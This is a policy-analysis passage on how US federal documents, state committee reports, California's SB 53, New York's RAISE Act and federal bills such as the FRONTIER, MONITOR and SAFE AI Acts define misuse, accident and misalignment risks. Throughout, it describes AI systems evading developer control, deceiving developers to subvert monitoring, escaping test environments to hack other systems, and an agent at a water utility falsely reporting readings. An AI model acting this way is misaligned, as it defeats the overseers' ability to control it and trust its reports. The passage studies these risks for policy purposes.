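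It is also unclear which of two misuse counts refers to fraud and which to cyberattacks. In their appendix, Hung and colleagues list 160 documents under fraud and scams but print the definition of cyberattacks and weapons below that name. They do the reverse for the 112 documents under cyberattacks. The names match the current MIT list, so the most likely explanation is that the two definitions were swapped. However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses an older numbering, gives fraud the number that cyberattacks have now, so the counts could instead be under the wrong names. The table follows the names. Both categories are misuse, so a swap would not change the comparison between framings, but these figures can't show whether federal officials write more about fraud than about cyberattacks and weapons.

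### Structural and economic risks

Federal documents mostly ignore other risks besides misalignment. Only 36 mention rising inequality or worse jobs, and 16 mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, none of them in detail. Nine mention multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, and none mention AI welfare. Hung and colleagues think the documents tend to neglect harms that are technically or politically complex, that are indirect, or that no one is clearly responsible for. This interpretation of their results, which they do not test, is close to Stone's view that a problem needs a culprit.

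They also observe more mentions of risks that fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy breaches and security flaws. This supports the first prediction, about harms that fit existing committees and laws. But environmental harm and job quality are about as rare in these documents as misalignment, even though the United States has had an environmental agency and a labour department for decades. This counts against the prediction and suggests that an existing institution is not enough to make a risk come up often.

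Competitive dynamics are a surprising exception, with 251 documents, more than a third of the federal AI documents. The category is meant for the danger that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems, and it seems unlikely that so many documents expressed that worry. Schiff's strategy documents often cited foreign rivals as a reason to move faster, and the language model may have counted similar passages as warnings about a race. Only 41 of the 251 documents scored 3, so many of the others may mention competition only in passing.

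### How reliable the scores are

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the full classification. Six documents are too few to check the rarer categories. If 5.6% of all documents mention misalignment, a random set of six would include none of them about 70% of the time. In that case, even perfect agreement between the model and the reviewers would not show how well the model recognises misalignment when a document mentions it.

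The model also tends to overcount risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, warns that the model sometimes counts a document as covering a risk because the document contains language about governance. The clearest case is "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight prove inadequate. The initiative once warned readers in its *AI Governance Map* not to rely on this category's high rank because the model had not interpreted the term well enough. Hung and colleagues' scoring rules exclude documents that merely describe how oversight works, but governance failure still ranks second in their count, with 267 documents.

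If the model overcounted misalignment to the same degree, the true figure is below 38. The model could also have missed provisions that describe misalignment in other words, such as a duty to test whether an AI system evades monitoring. Only very large errors would close the gap between misalignment and misuse or accident. Errors matter more for small differences, such as that between the depth figures for misalignment and accident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is running a systematic validation study.

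### What counts as a document

The count gives every document the same weight. A major executive order counts once, and so does section 14 of a flood forecasting law, which sets up a fellowship programme for hydrologists and mentions AI as a possible research topic. AGORA can list a section like this as a separate document, so a long law may appear more than once.

These counts also treat proposals the same as laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of all binding-type documents in the MIT map were enacted, 46% were defunct and 11% were still proposals, though the map includes some documents from outside the federal government. Hung and colleagues do not say how many of the 38 documents on misalignment became law. If most were bills that died, a few members of Congress worry about misalignment and the rest have never had to vote on it. Federal policy already deals with misalignment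 more than the breadth figure suggests if most of the documents were enacted.

AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Using a chatbot to defraud a pensioner is still fraud, and a carmaker can be liable for a crash whether or not software was driving. These general laws cover a good deal of misuse and accident but less misalignment, although product liability may cover some of it. Federal law as a whole is therefore probably even more weighted towards misuse and accident than the 684 documents are.

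This omission also makes another of the study's results hard to interpret. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. To calculate the gap for each sector and risk, Hung and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which gives a score of 1, but only 20% of the documents under fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Across all 24 risks, finance had a larger gap than any other sector. But banks already operate under extensive general regulation, and if the fraud and cyberattack counts were in fact swapped, the 20% would refer to documents about weapons and hacking.

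The expert comparison measures how the documents on a given risk divide among sectors, so it does not show whether 38 documents on misalignment are too few. The result would be the same if there were ten times as many, divided in the same way.

### Are officials just following the harm?

Officials may simply write about the harms they hear about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes 35% of the AI incidents in its tracker to malicious actors and 22% to failures and limitations of AI systems. Among incidents reported in 2025, the malicious share is 57%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors. A government that covered AI harms in proportion to these reports would write about fraud, scams and manipulation more than any other harm.

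Federal documents do not follow that pattern closely. Unreliable systems come up in more documents than any single kind of misuse, regardless of which count is the one for fraud. A likely reason is that many of these documents concern the government's own use of AI. National security comes up in 415 documents and the rest of public administration in 392, each more than half of the total. An agency about to buy software has good reason to ask whether it works, even if criminals cause most of the harm in the news. Some of the attention to accidents may therefore come from the government's role as a customer more than from any theory of what makes AI dangerous.

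The count ends six months before the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot show how officials reacted to the incidents of 2026. It does provide a baseline for testing the prediction that misalignment gets little attention until a focusing event. Before those incidents, provisions on misalignment were rare and somewhat less detailed than those on misuse, which fits the weaker version of the prediction. A later count with the same categories and model could test the rest.

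### State committees

Many American states asked a committee to study AI before they legislated. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published between 2020 and 2025. Some committees belong to legislatures and others to governors. The researchers sorted every risk mentioned in the reports, however briefly, into the same 24 MIT categories. They compared the results with an earlier version of the MIT database, which drew on 65 research documents.

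None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, against 48% of the research documents.

| Risk | State reports that mention it (of 18) | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 9 | 51% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 8 | 40% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 | 57% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 4 | 56% |
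| Unequal performance across groups | 9 | 17% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 2 | 25% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 1 | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0 | 48% |

Migineishvili and colleagues give percentages of 18 reports, from which the number of reports can be calculated. For cyberattacks and weapons, they give 13% in the text and 16% in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because three reports out of 18 is 16.7% and no whole number of reports gives 13%.

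The comparison with research is somewhat unfair to the committees. The MIT database consists of works that set out to classify AI risks, so they mention nearly everything. State reports serve other purposes, and some of these were only five pages long. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. Their statistical threshold for calling a difference notable is also lenient. If the 24 categories were independent, about five would cross it by chance, and five did. The result for misalignment doesn't depend on that threshold. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning it, the chance that all 18 would omit it would be less than one in 100,000.

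Comparing risks within the reports avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of sources. Eight committees mentioned fraud, nine mentioned disinformation and four mentioned unreliable systems, but none mentioned misalignment. This omission is more significant than it would be in a typical federal document, because the committees had to study AI in general, while a federal document may deal only with a research grant or a training course.

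But the committees also paid little attention to cyberattacks and weapons, which have an obvious human culprit. If blame alone explained their focus, terrorists using chatbots should have come up as often as scammers using them. Migineishvili and colleagues suggest that the committees underemphasised unlikely but severe harms in general, which fits the figures better. Misalignment may have been neglected both because nobody is clearly to blame for it and because its worst outcomes sounded remote. These two effects cannot be distinguished in the 18 reports.

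The committees were also more interested in what AI could do for their states than in what could go wrong. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving up to two points for benefits and two for risks in each area. On government services, the reports scored 30 of 36 possible points for benefits and 21 for risks. On agriculture, they described benefits but no risks. This may partly reflect whom the committees heard from. New Jersey's committee took advice from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry could plausibly keep uncomfortable subjects off an agenda this way, but this is not evidence that anyone tried. The university researchers could have raised misalignment, but apparently either they did not or the committee left it out.

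Some of the committees' recommendations would help against misalignment anyway. Georgia's committee wanted people to stay involved in decisions that AI systems make in sensitive sectors, and New Jersey's told agencies to keep humans actively involved when they use generative AI. At the water utility, a rule like that might have let an operator catch the agent that kept the pressure too high. It would have been less useful once the agent began reporting false readings, because an operator who trusted them would have had no reason to step in. A committee that thinks mainly about honest mistakes is unlikely to plan for false reports from the AI system itself.

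A risk's omission from a committee's report is also a poor guide to whether the state will later legislate on it. California's 2023 report on generative AI was one of the 18 that did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, but two years later the state enacted Senate Bill 53, which covers loss of control.

### State laws

State legislatures have been much more active than these reports might suggest. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. That count does not divide the laws by framing, but the subjects of more recent laws give some idea of what passes. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), a law firm's tracker, 13 states enacted or substantially updated AI laws between its previous update and the end of April 2026. The subjects included penalties for deepfakes, labels showing where digital content came from, companion chatbot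 safety, and the use of AI in health insurance. The first two mainly address people who deceive others, and the last two mostly concern products that may fail or harm the people who rely on them. Orrick's list only gives examples, so those laws could also include a provision on misalignment.

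## How American laws and bills define the danger

A law's subject gives only a rough idea of how its drafters framed the danger. Its definitions show more, because they determine what triggers a duty, who bears it, and whether it applies before a model's release or only after someone gets hurt.

Three texts from 29 September 2025 show how much these definitions can differ. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is mainly about loss of control. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers both misuse and loss of control and is the only one of the three to have become law.

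### Misuse: deepfakes and weapons

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed almost unanimously and President Trump signed in May 2025, covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown. It applies to real images and to "digital forgeries", meaning images made with AI or other software that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. Knowingly publishing a forgery of an adult without consent is a federal crime if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher either intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The offense involving adults is slightly wider than misuse, since a publisher who meant no harm can still be guilty if the image causes it.

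Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The company whose model generated the image has no duties under the Act. The offence hardly depends on AI either, since it also covers forgeries made by hand in photo-editing software. Congress mostly extended familiar criminal law to a new tool, against culprits whom few would defend, as the agenda-setting theories would predict. Other bills follow the same pattern. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed in February 2026 as introduced but not passed, would prohibit using AI to impersonate anyone with intent to defraud.

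The other main misuse proposal put the burden on developers. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework limited to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. They feared that terrorists or foreign adversaries would use a powerful model to develop a weapon or carry out an attack. The framework applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer would have to notify a federal overseer before training such a model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and get a licence before releasing it. Companies that sell large amounts of computing power would have to check their customers' identities. The senators turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, but that Congress ended a few weeks later without voting on it.

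A misuse framing can still be strict with AI companies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes wrongdoers after the fact, while Romney and his colleagues wanted to keep the model from being useful to them. The difference probably comes from the size of the harm. Prosecution may deter someone from publishing a fake photograph, but it would do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack, and it comes too late for the victims.

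### Accident: product liability and chatbots

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers under rules much like those for cars and kitchen appliances. A developer would be liable for a careless design if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It would also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Harm would include mental anguish and financial loss as well as physical injury.

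The bill applies when a particular person is harmed, and it requires no tests before release. Its sponsors rely on the threat of lawsuits to make companies careful before anyone is harmed. A plaintiff could argue that a badly chosen training reward is a design defect, which would bring misalignment under the bill. But the plaintiff would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a better design existed, and both are hard to show when developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn.

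State laws on chatbots also treat the danger mostly as a product that fails its users. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that Newsom signed or vetoed more than a dozen AI bills besides SB 53 that autumn. He signed Senate Bill 243, which regulates companion chatbots that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if they might reasonably think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and refer at-risk users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

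These duties apply while people are using the product, and they cover small operators as well as large ones. A similar federal bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, has support from both parties. Its sponsors list the dangers as harmful content, emotional dependence and exploitation of children's personal information in *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks* (Office of Sen. John Curtis). The first two can occur without anyone intending them, though exploitation may require intent.

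### The veto of Senate Bill 1047

California's first attempt to deal with misuse and misalignment together was Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from any of several causes: the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other threats to public safety of comparable severity, which could have included some large accidents.

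California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down completely before training one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside audits, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a committee's review of the later bill. SB 1047 would also have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

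Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

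The second objection is partly a disagreement about framing. Someone who worries about AI failing in a hospital will want to regulate how hospitals use it, and may find it strange to put heavy duties on a large model that only summarises emails. But if the worry is that the same model could help build a weapon or escape from its developer, what it can do matters wherever it is used. However, several large AI companies had lobbied against the bill, so Newsom's stated reasons may not be the whole explanation.

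### Catastrophic risk in Senate Bill 53

SB 53 keeps most of its predecessor's definition of the danger. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Because development and storage are included, harm that begins before release can count, for instance if thieves copy a model from the company's servers. All the harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not meet the definition, even though they total $2 billion.

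In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

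The weapons clause covers misuse, in which a model helps someone who wants a weapon. The term "expert-level" excludes help that any chemistry student could give. A separate exception excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

The clause on unsupervised crime is harder to classify because it describes what the model does but not why. A criminal might start an extortion agent and leave it running overnight, which would be misuse. An agent might also steal money because it learned that money helps it complete its tasks, which would be misalignment. The clause covers both cases, so the legislature did not have to decide which it feared more.

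This clause also avoids a problem with Deborah Stone's causal stories, which is that the law does not attribute intentions to software. Under SB 53, the test is whether the conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. Intention still matters to some extent, since murder and theft both require a state of mind, and a court would have to imagine a human with a comparable one. But the test lets the legislature regulate harmful conduct by a machine without calling the machine a criminal or pretending that somebody ordered the crime.

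This clause of SB 53 applies only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model, so it covers an AI system that hacks largely by itself but not one that assists a human hacker, however capably. If a hacker uses a model to attack a power company and approves every step, the clause does not apply. The weapons clause does not apply either, because it leaves out cyber weapons.

The clause on evading control is the shortest, and the closest to misalignment. It does not require a crime, a weapon, a malicious user, or evidence that the model has a goal of its own, which might be impossible to establish. But the thresholds still apply, so an escape that could not plausibly contribute to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

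SB 53's definition leaves out almost all ordinary accidents. If an AI agent overloads a power line because nobody told it about maintenance work, and 60 people die, the agent has not helped with a weapon or evaded control, and a human who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder. So "mixed" accurately describes SB 53 only if it means a mixture of misuse and misalignment. By contrast, the federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted mention unreliable systems far more often than misaligned ones.

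### What Senate Bill 53 requires

The duties depend on computing power and revenue, not on evidence that a particular model is dangerous. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Duty | Who bears it | When |
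|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review every year |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
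| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The legislature admitted that computing power and money are imperfect guides to risk. In the bill's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law. This partly answers Newsom's objection about smaller models, but legislators only promised to look at the problem later.

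The summaries in the third row go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The official digest, published by CalMatters, lists them beside the duty to publish a framework. The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. This is the law's most specific provision on misalignment, and it applies before the public has access to the model. It is evidence against a strong version of nondecision-making, in which companies would have kept internal deployment out of the bill. Still, a developer largely decides what to assess, and the public cannot see the summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

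Incident reporting became narrower late in the process. The California Assembly's analysis of the final amendments notes that legislators limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. As enacted, SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), if this results in death or bodily injury;
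- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under California's AI safety law, an agent's escape from its developer is not a reportable loss of control if nobody is injured, even if the agent spends a week on other companies' computers. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that is reportable without any harm, although it does not count when it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The law therefore suggests that its drafters took deceptive models at least as seriously as stolen ones, which is surprising because other American documents rarely mention misalignment. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the incident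 reports as part of a new reporting and oversight system. State officials are likely to learn more from that system about deception than about escapes that injure nobody.

SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models or create an agency to approve models. The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. Legislators thus kept most of SB 1047's description of the danger but dropped most of its remedies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already observed that bills in California, New York and Michigan were moving from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

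SB 53 also provides an early test of two theories about what happens when a powerful company conceals a danger. The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Stone's theory predicted that such a law would come early, while Schneider and Ingram's predicted that it would come late or be weak. The prohibition came early but is fairly weak, because the penalty is small and the final amendments exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. Both theories were partly right in this case, though one law cannot decide between them.

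California's state senate passed SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 in its final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it overrides any local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to the California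 law. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The amended Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, including the clause on evading control. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, groups the state frontier laws together because they share several features. All require the harm to come from a single incident. Their definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm and also cover models that deceive their developers. New York's law differs more in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The duties begin in January 2027.

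New York's original text named weapons and crimes by unsupervised models as the sources of critical harm, and had no separate clause on evading control. The amendments weakened the duties but extended the law's treatment of misalignment, most likely because legislators wanted the two states' rules to match, not because anyone in Albany had become more worried about rogue AI. Copying saves work when legislating on an unfamiliar danger, because another legislature has already done the drafting and bargaining.

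### Bills about loss of control

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closer to writing misalignment into federal law than any earlier bill discussed here. It defines a loss-of-control scenario to include an AI system that acts against its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, or subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms. It separately defines scheming, roughly as a system using deception or concealment to hide its abilities or aims or to weaken oversight.

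This definition of loss of control is much looser than the one Bengio and colleagues use. Read literally, it could include a customer service chatbot that breaks a company rule about refunds. But the breadth matters less than it might, because the bill's main duties don't depend on whether a loss of control has occurred. Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

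The testing programme would also look for other dangers, including the use of AI as a weapon by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and labour markets. Within a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the bill mentions nationalisation as one of them. A conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat agreed on this text a year before the incidents of 2026. Their agreement is evidence that individual legislators can take up misalignment without a focusing event, but not that a majority would, since the bill did not become law.

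Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most drastic bill on loss of control would ban artificial superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it at the start of that month (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Such a ban regulates development itself, even if the developer plans to use the system for good.

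Any such ban needs a definition of superintelligence that a court can apply. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines it, roughly, as a system that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. These are properties of a finished system. Enforcing a ban on building one means identifying it earlier, from its design or the results of partial training, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

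Some bills require much less of companies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power would apply whether the emergency came from a criminal, a malfunction or a misaligned model, which may help explain the proposal's appeal. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

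The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. A later law might use the information CAISI gathers. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support ways of pacing automated AI development.

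### The FRONTIER Act and its July text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds and the same three exceptions as California's SB 53, and almost the same three clauses. The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

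The bill differs from California's law in small but significant ways. Its weapons clause includes cyber weapons, so it covers a human hacker who uses a model to develop one. It replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available", which may be easier to check. Developers would also have to report loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt. California's law does not require them to report a harmless escape.

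Neither text defines loss of control, so a developer whose agent got out of its test environment for an hour could argue that it never lost control of the agent. This matters more in the federal bill, because in California the question comes up only if someone dies or is injured.

Obernolte and Trahan built the bill from part of a longer discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act. This took seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The draft did not list a model deceiving its developer as a reportable incident, as FPF notes, but the July bill does. The drafters added this provision about misalignment in that time, although they may simply have returned to the wording of the state laws.

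The July text also has a standard that California lacks. Independent verification organisations, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license, would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This cost-benefit test could be very permissive. A model with a considerable risk of disaster might pass if its developer could plausibly claim that it would help to cure cancer. The test is also easier to apply to accidents and misuse, for which there are some records, than to misalignment, which has seldom caused failures outside laboratories.

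The duties increase with a developer's size. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would publish a framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The framework would have to describe how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The stricter assessments would apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Regulators could raise these thresholds, and the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the computing total includes later modifications as well as the original training. Even so, regulators could not extend the law to an equally dangerous model built with less computing power than the threshold.

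Some supporters soon wanted more on misalignment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the original sponsors, asked for provisions on containing models. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

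### The three bills of December 2026

By early December there were three main federal proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

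| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised House proposal | Senate bill, introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
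| Safety requirement | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Standards that the government sets |
| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The last row shows a considerable change. The Great American AI Act could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If one of the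 December bills passes unchanged, California's and New York's definitions will remain in force alongside the federal one.

The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system. In Targeted News Service's copy of the announcement, Schiff's office calls frontier development the most advanced and most dangerous kind. Schiff's own explanation of the danger in September was mainly about misalignment. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) describes developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" and calls this science fiction come to life. But requiring government approval before release suits every framing, since regulators could refuse a model because it helps with bioweapons, is unreliable or resists shutdown. Such approval is less useful if the model does its damage inside the company before release.

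The SAFE AI Act would address that problem directly by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These provisions make little sense in a law only about misuse, because slower capability growth and human oversight are remedies for losing control of the technology, whether suddenly or gradually.

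The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Developers would then be responsible for misalignment, which had no responsible party in Stone's scheme. Nobody would need to prove that the developer wanted the harm. In that respect the draft resembles the AI LEAD Act, but it focuses on what a model does to people who never bought the product or agreed to its terms.

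The sponsors describe the danger somewhat differently in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use, which is closer to ordinary product safety. Testing before deployment addresses both concerns, so a bill can attract both kinds of supporter. A majority may agree on a remedy more easily than on a single account of what could go wrong.

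Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Politics may delay it further, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. That improves the prospects of bills whose main sponsors are Democrats, but Donald Trump could still veto them.

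### Laws and bills by framing

In the table below, "central" means that a text's definitions or main duties address the danger directly, "partly" means that broader wording or a secondary provision covers it, and a dash means that the text hardly addresses it. The FRONTIER Act entry follows the July 2026 definitions. The entries for the Sanders and Casar, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals are based on their announced purpose, their sponsors' explanations and Hashim and colleagues' comparison, which leave some cells unclear.

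| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment | Who bears the main duty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Federal law since May 2025 | Central | – | – | People who publish images; platforms | After publication |
| Romney and others' proposal | Expired in January 2025 | Central | – | – | Developers; sellers of computing power | Before training to release |
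| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Partly | Central | Partly | Developers; some deployers | After harm |
| California SB 243 | State law, in force since January 2026 | – | Central | – | Chatbot operators | During use |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Central | Partly | Central | Developers | Before training to after release |
| California SB 53 | State law, in force since January 2026 | Central | – | Central | Developers, mainly large ones | Internal use to after release |
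| New York RAISE Act, as amended | State law, in force from January 2027 | Central | – | Central | Large developers | Internal use to after release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Partly | Partly | Central | Developers | Before release |
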